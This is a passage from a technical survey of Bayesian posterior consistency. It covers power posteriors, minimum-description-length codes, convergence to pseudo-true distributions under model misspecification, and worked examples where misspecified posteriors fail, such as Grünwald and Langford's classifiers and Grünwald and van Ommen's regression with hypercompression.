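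E₀ ∫_A √R_n(f) Π(df) = ∫_A (1 − H²(f, f0)/2)ⁿ Π(df) ≤ (1 − ε²/2)ⁿ.

The numerator therefore falls exponentially however many densities A contains, since the prior probabilities enter without a square root and add up to at most 1. In Walker's theorem, the root applies to the integral over a whole piece, and the roots of infinitely many such integrals can have an infinite sum. In the denominator, Schwartz's argument applies to √R_n as well as R_n, so under KL support the denominator eventually stays above e^(−cn) for every c > 0.

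For η between 1/2 and 1, Hölder's inequality bounds the average of R_n(f)^η by (1 − H²/2)^(2(1−η)n), so the same proof works with a slower exponential rate. Walker and Hjort had proved Hellinger consistency only for η = 1/2, and had shown convergence in a related distance for other powers. *On strong Hellinger consistency of posterior distributions* (Xing and Ranneby, 2012) extended the Hellinger result to every power below 1.

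In Barron's example, a jagged density that fits all n observations has √R_n = 2^(n/2). When the data are uniform, a given jagged density fits them all with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the expected contribution of the jagged half of the prior is ½ × 2^(−n/2), or 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ after 100 observations. If the transformed observations sum to S = 0, the smooth half contributes 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, about 500 million times as much. In the same sample, the ordinary posterior odds are at least 13 million to 1 in favor of the jagged half.

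A power closer to 1 also works but needs more observations. With η = 0.9, the jagged half's expected contribution falls like 2^(−n/10). The smooth half overtakes it at around 650 observations if S stays near 0.

The power posterior also gives a sufficient condition for the ordinary posterior to be consistent. If M_n is the maximum of the likelihood ratio R_n over the model, then R_n is at most √M_n √R_n, so the numerator of the ordinary posterior is at most √M_n times that of the power posterior. Under KL support, the ordinary posterior is therefore Hellinger consistent whenever M_n grows more slowly than every exponential. In a regular model with d parameters, 2 ln M_n behaves like a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom and does not grow, so the condition holds. In Barron's model M_n is 2ⁿ, so the condition fails. The condition is far from necessary. In the one-parameter family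 with densities proportional to 1 + cos θx, some very large θ puts a peak of the density near every observation, so M_n is also close to 2ⁿ, yet the posterior is consistent under most priors.

### What the weaker likelihood costs

Since R_n(f)^η Π(df) equals R_n(f) times Π(df)/R_n(f)^(1−η), we can read the power posterior as ordinary Bayesian updating from a prior that depends on the data and gives less weight to the densities that fit them best. With η = 1/2, a jagged density that has tracked 100 observations has its prior weight divided by 2⁵⁰. This explains why the method works, but a prior that depends on the data cannot represent anyone's opinion before seeing them, and Doob's argument does not apply to it.

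The drawback of weakening the likelihood is that the learner treats n independent observations as if there were only ηn of them. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads and a uniform prior, the ordinary posterior puts 95 percent of its probability between 0.469 and 0.531. With η = 1/2, the interval is 0.456 to 0.544. If the coin is fair, intervals computed with η = 1/2 contain the true value about 99.4 percent of the time, so the learner is less certain than the data justify. In the two-coin example, 1,000 tosses move the log odds by about 10 instead of 20. The theorems allow η = 0.99, which widens intervals by only half a percent, but protection against jagged densities then takes very many observations.

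Pólya trees need less smoothing under a power posterior because KL support is the only condition for consistency. The table is for q = 0.1 and a density f0 whose KL divergence from the uniform density is finite.

| Guarantee of Hellinger consistency | Growth of a_k | Standard deviation of a proportion at level 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior, 1999 sieve theorem | 8^k | 0.00001 |
| Ordinary posterior, Walker's theorem | k^(3+q) | 0.010 |
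| Power posterior | k^(2+q) | 0.031 |

In an abstract for a statistics seminar, Martin (2014) wrote that raising the likelihood to an arbitrary fractional power avoids all known non-trivial examples of inconsistency. This is right for Barron's example but too broad if it includes priors without KL support. In Freedman's infinite die, a candidate that assigns probability 0 to every face above m has likelihood 0 after a single roll above m, and any positive power of 0 is 0. The evidence against the wrong distribution Q grows at η times its former rate, while the prior penalty on Q's surviving rivals grows as fast as before, so the learner still converges on Q.

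### Two-part codes

Information theorists had met the same difference between full and weakened likelihoods a decade earlier. A code can describe an outcome of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits, so one can transmit a data set by first naming a candidate distribution from a countable list and then encoding the data with it. Barron, Huang and colleagues (2008), in *MDL, Penalized Likelihood, and Statistical Risk*, call this a two-stage code. Code lengths for the candidates correspond to prior probabilities π_k, because short names must be rare. The estimator picks the candidate p_k with the smallest value of

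ln(1/p_k(data)) + λ ln(1/π_k).

With λ = 1, this minimises the total description length and selects the candidate with the highest posterior probability. With λ > 1, it selects the candidate with the highest weight in the power posterior with η = 1/λ.

Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, showed that a quantity they named the index of resolvability bounds the estimator's rate of convergence. The index is the minimum over candidates p_k of KL(f0, p_k) + (λ/n) ln(1/π_k), so it balances how well a candidate approximates the truth against the length of its description. The bound holds in squared Hellinger distance for λ > 1, but for λ = 1 they proved only that the estimated probabilities of events converge.

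In *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy*, Zhang (2006) turned these results into finite-sample bounds. With λ = 2, the expected H² between f0 and the chosen candidate is at most the index of resolvability.

When f0 is on the list with probability π₀, this has a short proof. The chosen candidate has the largest value of π_k√R_n(p_k), which is at least π₀ because the value for f0 is π₀. Dividing each term π_k√R_n(p_k) by (1 − H²(p_k, f0)/2)ⁿ gives terms whose sum has expected value 1 under f0. The chosen candidate's term is at least π₀e^(nH²/2), where H is its Hellinger distance from f0, so the expected value of e^(nH²/2) is at most 1/π₀. By Jensen's inequality, the expected H² is at most (2/n) ln(1/π₀). With a million equally likely candidates and 10,000 observations, this bound is 0.0028.

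Zhang also shows that no such bound can hold for λ = 1. In the counterexample, the true distribution is uniform on 2m points, with m much larger than n, and has prior probability 1/4. The remaining 3/4 is split equally among 2ⁿ wrong distributions, each uniform on a randomly chosen half of the points. A wrong distribution whose half contains all n observations has a likelihood ratio of 2ⁿ against the truth and a prior probability of ¾ × 2⁻ⁿ. The product is 3/4, which exceeds the truth's 1/4, so a wrong distribution is selected. However large n is, the probability that this happens is at least 39 percent, and it is about 63 percent when m is very large. Yet the index of resolvability is at most (ln 4)/n. With λ = 2, the true distribution is always selected when n is at least 4.

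The same bounds carry over from the chosen candidate to the whole posterior. For the power posterior with η = 1/2, Zhang's theorem implies that the expected posterior average of H²(f, f0) is at most

δ + (2/n) ln(1/π)

for every δ > 0, where π is the prior probability of densities with KL(f0, f) ≤ δ. If δ is 0.001 and π is one in a million, the bound after 100,000 observations is 0.0013. It resembles the bound on the average error of the ordinary learner's predictions, but it applies to the posterior itself and at each sample size separately. Of the three conditions in the rate theorem of Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, only a form of the third remains, which asks for enough prior probability near the truth.

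The ordinary posterior has no bound of this kind, as Zhang's example shows. When one wrong distribution covers the data, the ordinary posterior gives it 75 percent of the probability at every sample size, while the power posterior gives it about 0.3 percent after 20 observations.

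## 1966–2013: what the posterior converges to when no hypothesis is true

Nearly all the guarantees so far require the prior to give positive probability to densities arbitrarily close to the truth in KL divergence. Fitting a normal distribution to non-normal data violates this requirement. The model is misspecified, and Hellinger consistency is impossible because every hypothesis lies some distance from f0. The posterior usually still concentrates, however. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions it concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

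Suppose f and g are two false hypotheses. Each observation adds ln(f/g) to the log odds on f against g, and the average of this amount under f0 is KL(f0, g) − KL(f0, f). By the law of large numbers, the odds on the hypothesis with the smaller KL divergence grow exponentially. This is why the learner with the 0.5 and 0.6 coins converges on 0.6 when the real probability is 0.7: the divergence is 0.082 for the 0.5 coin and 0.022 for the 0.6 coin. If 70 of the first 100 tosses are heads, even prior odds become about 430 to 1 in favor of 0.6.

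Statisticians call the nearest hypothesis the pseudo-true distribution, written f* here. If the true distribution f0 is among the hypotheses, f* is f0. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), Berk gave conditions under which the posterior converges to a single point whether or not the model is true, and found that exponential models behave well under mild assumptions.

### Two wrong coins

Several hypotheses can tie for nearest. Berk gave an example in which the posterior then fails to converge to any distribution over them.

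Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner allows only heads probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4 and starts with even odds. Both hypotheses have a KL divergence of 0.144 from the truth. Each head triples the odds on the 3/4 coin and each tail divides them by three, so the odds are

3^(heads − tails).

After 10,000 tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of 100, and 3¹⁰⁰ is about 5 × 10⁴⁷. There is a 96 percent chance that the posterior odds favor one of the two wrong coins by at least 729 to 1.

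The learner does not stay with that coin, because the difference is a symmetric random walk, which returns to zero infinitely often with probability 1. There is an even chance that it does so between toss 10,000 and toss 20,000. At each return, the learner is back at even odds, and it soon becomes nearly certain again, perhaps of the other coin. The data make its predictions worse, since before the first toss it correctly gave heads a probability of one half.

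Diaconis and Freedman's location example works the same way. Their learner in effect allows only Cauchy densities, and two of these tie for nearest to the true density. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, give another example, which they call somewhat artificial. The data are standard normal, and the learner allows only normal distributions with variance 1 and a mean of at least 1 or at most −1. Exact ties need a coincidence, but near ties cause similar trouble in finite samples. If the coin's true heads probability is 0.501, the 3/4 coin is nearer, but after 10,000 tosses the learner still favors the 1/4 coin about 42 percent of the time.

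### Why KL divergence and not Hellinger distance

Hellinger distance appears in the earlier proofs because the average of √(f/f0) under f0 is 1 − H²(f, f0)/2, where f is a hypothesis and f0 is the true density. When the comparison is between two false hypotheses f and g, the data still come from f0, but the likelihood ratio is f/g, and the distances H(f, f0) and H(g, f0) do not determine which hypothesis the posterior favors.

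Suppose a machine breaks down on 1 percent of days, and the learner's two hypotheses are 0.01 percent and 5 percent.

| Hypothesis | Total variation | H² | KL(f0, f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 0.0099 | 0.0081 | 0.0362 |
| 5 percent | 0.0400 | 0.0157 | 0.0247 |

The lower figure is closer to the truth in both total variation and Hellinger distance, but the learner converges on 5 percent. Over 1,000 days with ten breakdowns, the odds in favor of 5 percent rise to about 95,000 to 1. Each breakdown is 500 times as probable under the 5 percent hypothesis, which outweighs the small advantage the lower figure gains on each day without a breakdown.

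A hypothesis's log-likelihood falls sharply when it gives a low probability to something that happens. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that the pseudo-true distribution is therefore sensitive to outliers and to the tails of the model. For example, suppose 99 percent of the data come from a standard normal distribution and 1 percent from a normal distribution with mean 100, perhaps because someone recorded them in the wrong units. If the model contains the normal distributions with variance 1, the nearest in KL divergence has the data's mean, 1. Its H² from the truth is 0.244, while the standard normal's is only 0.010.

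Whether this is a defect depends on the use. The KL-nearest hypothesis is the best one for a forecaster scored by logarithmic loss, but few people who fit a normal distribution want 1 percent of the data to move the centre this far. Jewson reviews methods that replace the log-likelihood with another loss, which changes what the posterior converges to. A loss based on Hellinger distance is one option, but it requires a nonparametric density estimate, so it is practical only for low-dimensional data.

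### Tests for a truth outside the model

Berk's argument is easy for a finite list of hypotheses. For an infinite one, the natural step is to replace f0 with f* in the likelihood ratio. The posterior probability of a set A is then the integral of ∏ f(X_i)/f*(X_i) over A divided by the same integral over the whole model. The denominator is no harder to handle than before. It shrinks more slowly than any exponential if, for every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the hypotheses whose KL divergence from f0 is within ε of the minimum.

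The numerator is harder, because the average of f/f* under f0 can exceed 1. Suppose the true heads probability is 0.51, so that f* is the 3/4 coin, and let f be the 1/4 coin. The average of f/f* is 0.51/3 + 0.49 × 3 = 1.64. The average of √(f/f*) is 1.14, so the square-root argument fails too. A much smaller power, α = 0.018, works because the average of (f/f*)^α is 0.9998, and the nth power of this number shrinks, though slowly, as n grows. Some small power always works for a single f that is farther from the truth than f*, because (1 − E₀(f/f*)^α)/α rises to the difference between their KL divergences as α falls to 0.

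Kleijn and van der Vaart built a general theorem on such powers. In the well-specified case, a test has to distinguish f0 from each bad density f. Here it has to distinguish f0 from f × f0/f*, which need not integrate to 1 and so may not be a probability density at all. They consider the hypotheses at distance between ε and 2ε from f* and count how many convex sets it takes to cover them, such that every p in each set satisfies

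E₀(p/f*)^α ≤ e^(−ε²/4) for some α between 0 and 1.

If this number is finite and bounded over all large enough ε, and the prior gives positive probability to suitable KL neighbourhoods of f*, then the posterior concentrates around f*. These neighbourhoods also limit the average squared logarithm of f/f*, as in the rate theorem of Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart. A quantitative version of this result gives rates of convergence.

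The sets must be convex, meaning that they contain all mixtures of their members, because a learner confined to a set predicts with such mixtures. This makes the condition stronger than an ordinary entropy bound, since two hypotheses that are both worse than f* may have a mixture that is better than f*. Small Hellinger balls always qualify when the truth is in the model, but may fail when it is not. Kleijn and van der Vaart say that the new way of counting is essential even for the one-dimensional normal location model.

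### What convexity of the model buys

The difficulty largely disappears if the model itself is convex. Take any f in the model. The mixtures (1 − λ)f* + λf are also in the model, so none of them is nearer to the truth than f*, and the KL divergence cannot fall as λ increases from 0. Its initial slope is 1 − E₀(f/f*), which gives

E₀(f/f*) ≤ 1.

Now define a weighted Hellinger distance d by

d²(f, g) = ∫ (√f − √g)² (f0/f*).

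Expanding the square and using the inequality above gives

E₀√(f/f*) ≤ 1 − d²(f, f*)/2.

This is the earlier formula for √(f/f0), with the equality replaced by an inequality and H by a weighted distance d. The square-root argument works again, and an ordinary count of balls in d is enough for the theorem. Convexity also rules out genuine ties. A learner who allows every heads probability from 1/4 to 3/4 has a convex model, which contains the fair coin.

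Mixtures of normal densities with variance 1 and means in a bounded interval form a convex model. Kleijn and van der Vaart put a Dirichlet prior on the distribution of the means and assume that f0/f* is bounded. The posterior then concentrates around f* at the rate ln n/√n in the weighted distance, even if f0 is not such a mixture.

The weight f0/f* is zero wherever no data fall, so the weighted distance ignores differences there. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give an example in which the data are uniform on [0, 1], f* is uniform on [0, 2], and the prior covers a sequence of densities with heights just below 1/2 on [0, 1] and the rest of their probability between 1 and 1.5. These densities approach f* in KL divergence from f0, but their H² from f* stays above 0.29. They present this as a reason to add assumptions. But the densities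 differ noticeably from f* only to the right of 1, where no data fall, and the posterior does converge in the weighted distance, which is the most that any amount of data could achieve.

### Models that are not convex

Most families with a few parameters are not convex, since the average of two normal densities is not normal. Ramamoorthi and colleagues prove convergence with probability 1 for such models, without constructing tests. They measure distance by ∫|f − g| f0/f* and assume that

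- the prior gives positive probability to the hypotheses whose KL divergence is within ε of the minimum, for every ε > 0;
- for each neighbourhood of f*, a single power α makes the average of (f/f*)^α at most some number below 1 for every f outside it; and
- small balls cover the hypotheses outside the neighbourhood, and their prior probabilities raised to the power α have a finite sum.

They also allow a sieve instead of the third condition. The prior probability outside the sieve must then be below e^(−nΔ), with Δ more than twice KL(f0, f*). Any exponential rate was enough in the well-specified theorems, but a faster one is necessary here because the likelihood of f* falls like e^(−nKL(f0, f*)) relative to the likelihood of f0. The factor of two comes from how the proof uses Markov's inequality, and a sharper choice of threshold removes it. If the model is compact in this distance, the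 first condition alone is enough.

De Blasi and Walker (2012), in *Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models*, extend Walker's square-root theorem and keep the ordinary Hellinger distance. They study convergence to the set of all densities that attain the minimum KL divergence, including limits of hypotheses. They keep f0 in the likelihood ratio and require the prior probabilities of small balls, raised to the power α, to have a finite sum for every α below 1/2, whereas one power is enough when the model contains the truth. The radius of the balls, 2(α²/2)^(1/(2α)), also shrinks as α decreases, from about 0.002 at α = 0.25 to about 6 × 10⁻¹² at α = 0.1.

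Bernstein polynomial and cosine-series priors meet the stricter condition under the same assumptions as before. For Dirichlet mixtures of normals, the base measure must now have exponentially light tails instead of only a finite mean. De Blasi and Walker recommend choosing a prior that satisfies the stricter condition, because nobody knows whether the model contains the truth.

The paper's main theorem, which excludes hypotheses for each fixed α, seems sound, but the step from there to convergence on the nearest densities has a gap. The proof treats two notions of convergence of sets as equivalent, and these can differ when the model is not compact. A counterexample shows that the gap matters. Let the truth be uniform on [0, 1], and let f* have KL divergence 0.2. The other hypotheses are g₁, g₂, …, where g_k alternates between heights of about 1.5 and 0.5 on finer and finer pieces as k grows,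 except on a region of length 1/k where its height is e^(−k). That region adds 1 to the KL divergence of g_k, bringing it to about 1.14, so f* is the nearest. But a sample of size n much smaller than k will probably miss the region, and on such a sample the likelihood of g_k is higher than that of f* by a factor of about e^(0.056n). If the prior probability of g_k falls like e^(−√k), the sums are finite for every α, yet the posterior moves to later and later g_k instead of converging on f*.

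Ramamoorthi and colleagues' second condition excludes this example, because no single power works for every g_k. Compactness would also exclude it. The example shows that the KL target can depend on events too rare to have occurred yet, because those events alone can put a hypothesis far from the truth in KL divergence.

### Credible intervals with the wrong coverage

Even when the posterior concentrates on f*, the learner may be wrong about how precisely the data have located it. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior in a well-specified model with a few parameters is approximately normal for large n, and a 95 percent credible interval, which holds 95 percent of the posterior probability, contains the true parameter in about 95 percent of samples.

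Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that the posterior remains approximately normal and centred at the maximum likelihood estimate when the model is wrong. The posterior variance is 1/(nV), where V is the curvature of KL(f0, f_θ) at the pseudo-true parameter θ*. The variance of the estimate across samples is J/(nV²), where J is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood at θ*. The two variances are equal if J = V, which holds in a correct model but usually not in a wrong one.

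One example is a normal model with variance 1 and unknown mean, fitted to normal data with standard deviation σ. The posterior converges to the right mean, but its 95 percent interval has a half-width of 1.96/√n whatever the value of σ, while 95 percent coverage requires 1.96σ/√n.

| True standard deviation σ | Samples in which the 95 percent interval contains the mean |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.99 percent |
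| 1 | 95 percent |
| 2 | 67 percent |
| 3 | 49 percent |
| 10 | 16 percent |

More data do not help, because both widths shrink at the same rate.

The power posterior can correct the width in this case. With learning rate η, the posterior variance is 1/(ηn), so η = 1/σ² gives the right width. For σ = 2, η = 1/4, so each observation counts as a quarter of one. For σ = 0.5, the right η is 4 because the ordinary posterior is too wide. Jewson lists several ways to choose η from the data and notes that a single learning rate cannot generally correct the intervals for all of a model's parameters at once. Other methods adjust the curvature of the log-likelihood directly.

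### True and pseudo-true parameters

Even a correct interval for θ* is useful only if θ* is worth knowing, as it is when analysts use the asymmetric Laplace density to estimate quantiles of data that they do not believe follow it. For the median, this model's log-likelihood is a constant minus half the absolute error. The median minimises the average absolute error, so the KL-nearest hypothesis has the right median. *Posterior consistency in misspecified models for i.n.i.d response* (Sriram and Ramamoorthi, 2014) shows that the posterior concentrates on the true quantile if the true density is continuous and positive there, the data have a finite mean, and the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the quantile. Similarly, Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 results show that, under suitable conditions, the posterior for a regression with normal errors concentrates on the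 true regression function even when the errors are not normal.

In economics the parameter often has a meaning outside the model, such as the average effect of a treatment, and its true value may differ from the pseudo-true value. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, study when a Bayesian who knows the exact distribution of the data but doubts the model would believe that the two are equal. In their setting, the Bayesian would believe this only under priors that make misspecification negligible, and the result no longer holds after small changes to those priors.

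Suppose a model implies that two population averages both equal θ, but they turn out to be 1 and 3. With equal weights, the pseudo-true value is 2. If the learner has a flat prior on θ and believes that each average differs from θ by an independent normal error with standard deviation τ, the posterior for θ is centred on 2 with standard deviation τ/√2. It concentrates on 2 only if τ tends to 0, even though at least one of the averages must differ from θ by 1 or more. With τ = 0.1, the posterior standard deviation is 0.07. If the learner had given τ = 1 a prior probability of one in a million, the gap between the averages would have made τ = 1 almost certain, and the posterior standard deviation would be 0.71.

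Andrews and colleagues propose intervals centred on the pseudo-true value, with a width that grows with the observed misfit. For every prior in their class, these intervals cover the true parameter at the stated rate on average. They seem to represent the uncertainty better than a narrow interval around 2, though they still rely on the assumption that the errors have no preferred direction.

### Priors with no hypothesis at finite divergence

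Berk's rule is useless if every hypothesis has infinite KL divergence from the truth. Mildner, Giampouras and Damoulas (2025), in *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors Under Prior Misspecification*, call a prior severely misspecified if it assigns probability 1 to such hypotheses, and note that existing consistency theorems then do not apply.

Freedman's infinite die shows that a posterior can converge to the truth even without the guarantee that it will. In the simplified version, the wrong distribution Q is the only hypothesis at finite divergence from the truth, so the posterior converges to Q, as Berk's rule predicts. If Q is removed, the prior is severely misspecified, but the posterior converges to the truth because the hypotheses that the data don't rule out approach the true distribution as the largest roll grows.

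Mildner and colleagues change the penalty that keeps the posterior close to the prior. The ordinary posterior is the distribution over hypotheses that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the data, averaged over that distribution, plus its KL divergence from the prior. The KL divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to a set with zero prior probability. They replace it with a bounded penalty, such as total variation, and may also replace the log-likelihood with another loss. If one hypothesis fits better than another by 0.01 per observation, its advantage reaches 100 after 10,000 observations, which outweighs any penalty capped at 10. Under their assumptions, the new posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest loss whatever the prior, at a rate just slower than 1/n, where n is the number of observations.

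The bounded penalty also removes a protection against overfitting. For large n, the new posterior must fit the data almost as well as the best-fitting hypothesis, so it behaves like maximum likelihood. In the cosine family, a learner with a bounded penalty would choose very large frequencies that fit the data, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating finds the truth under most priors.

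## 2004–2026: examples where a misspecified posterior fails

When the model contains the true distribution and the prior gives it positive probability, Doob's theorem guarantees that the posterior converges to it. When the model is misspecified, there is no such guarantee for f*, the hypothesis nearest to the truth. In 2004 Peter Grünwald and John Langford constructed an example in which f* can have any prior probability below 1, yet the posterior concentrates on much worse hypotheses no matter how much data the learner sees.

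### One good classifier among infinitely many bad ones

In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford (2004) studied classifiers, rules that predict a 0 or 1 label from an example's features. A classifier is not a probability distribution, so Bayes' theorem does not apply to it directly. A common remedy is to assume that the classifier is wrong with some fixed probability θ, whatever the features. If it makes k mistakes on n examples, the likelihood of the labels is θ^k(1 − θ)^(n−k). The learner has a prior over the classifiers and an independent prior over θ, which can be uniform.

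If the lowest error rate among the classifiers in this model is below one half, f* is the classifier with that rate, paired with a θ equal to it. A posterior concentrated on f* would therefore give the learner the best classifier available.

The label of each example is a fair coin toss. One good classifier, c₀, is wrong with probability μ on every example. There are also infinitely many bad classifiers, c₁, c₂ and so on. All of them are correct on easy examples, and each is wrong with probability 1/2 on hard ones, independently of the others. If a share 2μ′ of the examples is hard, each bad classifier has an error rate of μ′.

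Suppose c₀ is wrong 20 percent of the time and 60 percent of examples are hard, so that each bad classifier is wrong 30 percent of the time. The prior gives c₀ probability one half and spreads the other half over the bad classifiers, with the probability of c_k falling like 1/(k ln² k). After 1,000 examples, of which about 600 are hard, any given bad classifier has made no mistakes with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. Because the list is infinite, a bad classifier with no mistakes typically appears somewhere around position 2⁶⁰⁰. Its prior probability is between 2⁻⁶²⁰ and 2⁻⁶¹⁹.

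c₀ has made about 200 mistakes, while another classifier on the list has made none. After averaging over θ, the labels are about 2⁷¹⁷ times as probable under that classifier as under c₀. Once the prior is included, the posterior odds against c₀ are roughly 2⁹⁸ to one, or 10²⁹ to one, and they grow exponentially with more data. Every classifier eventually makes a mistake, but there is always another further down the list that has made none so far.

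In general, finding a bad classifier with a perfect record costs about 2μ′ bits of prior probability per example. The mistakes of c₀ cost it h(μ) bits of likelihood per example, where

h(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ)

is the binary entropy. The bad classifiers win if μ′ < h(μ)/2. For μ = 0.2, h(μ) is 0.722, so the most probable classifier can have an error rate of nearly 0.36. This gap of 0.16 is the largest that the construction allows for any μ. Grünwald and Langford proved that the failure occurs with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−2√n) for all large n. The same failure affects a two-part code that is often used for classification.

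A learner who averages over the whole posterior can do even worse. Suppose the bad classifiers are wrong on 51 percent of hard examples instead of half. The posterior spreads over a huge number of them, so on a new hard example about 51 percent of its weight is on the wrong label, and the learner almost always predicts wrongly. With μ = 0.2, the posterior still favors the bad classifiers when 70 percent of examples are hard. The learner is then wrong about 70 percent of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin, even though its prior gave probability one half to a classifier that is wrong only 20 percent of the time.

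The learner cannot do much worse than this. Whenever it predicts the wrong label, it has given the true label a probability of at most one half, so its logarithmic loss is at least one bit. The bound on total prediction error applies here with c₀ in place of the truth, so the learner's total loss is at most nh(μ) bits plus a term of smaller order. Grünwald and Langford conclude that the learner's long-run share of mistakes cannot exceed h(μ), which is 0.722 here.

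### What the failure needs

The construction requires a prior with a heavy tail. If the probability of c_k falls like 1/k^d, the construction works only for μ′ below h(μ)/(2d). With d = 2, an error rate of 0.1 can still rise to 0.117, but a rate of 0.2 is safe from this construction. If the prior falls exponentially in k, a classifier at position 2⁶⁰⁰ has too little prior probability for the posterior to favor it. Grünwald and Langford point out that heavy tails are common in practice, for example in Jorma Rissanen's universal prior for the integers.

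The bad classifiers fit the data by chance, like the jagged densities in Barron's 1988 example. In Barron's example, however, the posterior would be consistent if the uniform density had any positive prior probability. Here the prior probability of c₀ can be any number below 1, and the posterior still fails. The model is wrong only in assuming that c₀ errs equally often on all examples, or that no other classifier carries further information about the label.

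One variant has only the first of these mistakes, the assumption that the noise rate is constant. In it, c₀ is right on every easy example and wrong on a third of the hard ones, which keeps its error rate at 0.2. No classifier can do better than c₀ on this data, but the noise is heteroskedastic, meaning that it varies with the features. The same proof still applies.

The learner's prior and data contain enough information to find c₀. Grünwald and Langford show this with a rule that picks the classifier with the smallest value of

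training error + √((ln(1/π_c) + ln n)/(2n)),

where π_c is the prior probability of classifier c. In the example with 1,000 examples, this is about 0.26 for c₀ and about 0.47 for the bad classifier with a perfect record. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, the quantity exceeds the true error rate of every classifier at once, so a bad classifier almost never scores below 0.3. The rule converges to the lowest error rate for any prior that gives every classifier positive probability.

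Replacing the model with the set of all mixtures of its members would restore convergence, since convex models do not have this problem. But Grünwald and Langford warn that the mixture nearest to the truth in KL divergence may classify worse than c₀. They also concede that few Bayesians had applied a single noise rate to classifiers with 0/1 outputs. Users of decision trees, for instance, usually estimate a separate noise rate for each leaf, which avoids the misspecification but makes the model much larger.

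### Regression with half the data at the origin

The classification example requires infinitely many independent guessers, which leaves open whether similar failures occur in ordinary statistics. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, looked for the same failure in linear regression with standard priors. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), a shorter version with the same title, explains the cause more clearly.

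Their model M_p predicts a variable Y as a linear function of the first p of up to 50 or 100 variables, plus normal noise with constant variance σ². The learner averages over all the models, with a prior on p proportional to 1/((p + 2) ln²(p + 2)). Given p, the coefficients have a normal prior centred at 0 and σ² has an inverse-gamma prior.

In the main experiment, a fair coin decides whether all the variables and Y in an observation are exactly 0. Otherwise, the variables are independent standard normal draws, and Y is 0.1 times the sum of the first four plus normal noise with variance 1/20. The best hypothesis f* is in M₄, which has about 3 percent of the prior probability when there are up to 50 variables. f* has the correct regression function, and its σ² is 1/40, the average of the two noise variances. As in the classification variant, the only false assumption is that the noise level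 is constant.

The correct regression function, f*, passes exactly through the points at the origin, yet the posterior moved to models with more and more variables as the sample grew. Averaged over 30 runs with up to 50 variables, its expected squared error was about three times that of f* until the sample reached roughly 100 observations. The posterior was also overconfident, with predicted errors much smaller than its actual errors.

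A simpler version with polynomials shows the same behaviour. The true regression function is 0 everywhere, half of the data are at (0, 0), and the learner considers polynomials of degree up to 50. After 100 observations, the posterior mean is a wiggly curve. If the learner sees only the points away from the origin, for which the model is correct, the curve is nearly flat. So the extra points at (0, 0) cause the overfitting, even though the true function fits them exactly.

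The posterior eventually recovered with up to 50 variables, and also with up to 100, but only at much larger sample sizes. In a control experiment with constant noise, the posterior performed very well, and doubling the number of variables made no visible difference. Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many variables the posterior would never recover. They do not prove this, but in the supplementary material to the 2017 paper they show that it would not contradict known theorems. De Blasi and Walker's conditions guarantee recovery for any finite number of variables, because finitely many Hellinger balls of any given radius then cover the model. With infinitely many variables, no finite number of small balls covers it.

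### Hypercompression

The learner's predictions have low logarithmic loss throughout this failure. For the first 100 or so observations, their loss is even lower than that of f*. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because lower logarithmic loss corresponds to a shorter code for the data.

In the classification example, c₀ has an average loss of 0.722 bits per label. The mixture of bad classifiers gives the correct label a probability near 1 on easy examples and one half on hard ones, so with 60 percent hard examples its average loss is about 0.6 bits. Each bad classifier on its own has a loss of at least h(0.3), or 0.881 bits. Disagreement among the bad classifiers marks an example as hard. No single member of the model can represent this variation in difficulty, because each one has a constant noise rate.

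Something similar happens in the regression. When the true regression function is 0, f* always predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/40. A different predictor is a mixture of hypotheses that all pass through the origin with a noise variance of only 0.005, but have very different coefficients. At the origin, they all predict 0 with great precision. At a typical other point, their predictions vary. If the variance of these predictions is 0.045, the mixture there is normal with variance 0.05, which is exactly right. The table gives the average logarithmic loss for both examples, in nats. The loss can be negative because a probability density can exceed 1.

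| Example | f* | One hypothesis from the mixture | The mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, 60 percent hard examples | 0.50 | at least 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Regression, half the data at the origin | −0.43 | 3.02 | −0.90 |

A hypothesis drawn at random from the regression mixture puts nearly all its probability on badly wrong values everywhere except at the origin. The mixture as a whole still beats f* by 0.48 nats per observation, so each observation multiplies the odds in its favor by about 1.6.

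The posterior can stay on the hypotheses in such a mixture because the bound on the learner's prediction error is one-sided. If the prior gives enough probability to the hypotheses near f*, the learner's total loss can exceed that of f* by only a small amount, which grows like ln n in this regression. But the bound does not limit how far the loss can fall below that of f*. When the model contains the truth or is convex, no mixture has a smaller expected loss than f*. Otherwise, the posterior can stay on bad hypotheses as long as their mixture predicts at least as well as f*.

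Grünwald and van Ommen argue that, with independent data and enough prior probability near f*, this is the only way the posterior can fail to concentrate near f*. In a correct model the mixture can match the true distribution but not beat it, a milder case they call spurious compression. They count Zhang's example, in which the true distribution keeps only a quarter of the posterior probability, as spurious compression.

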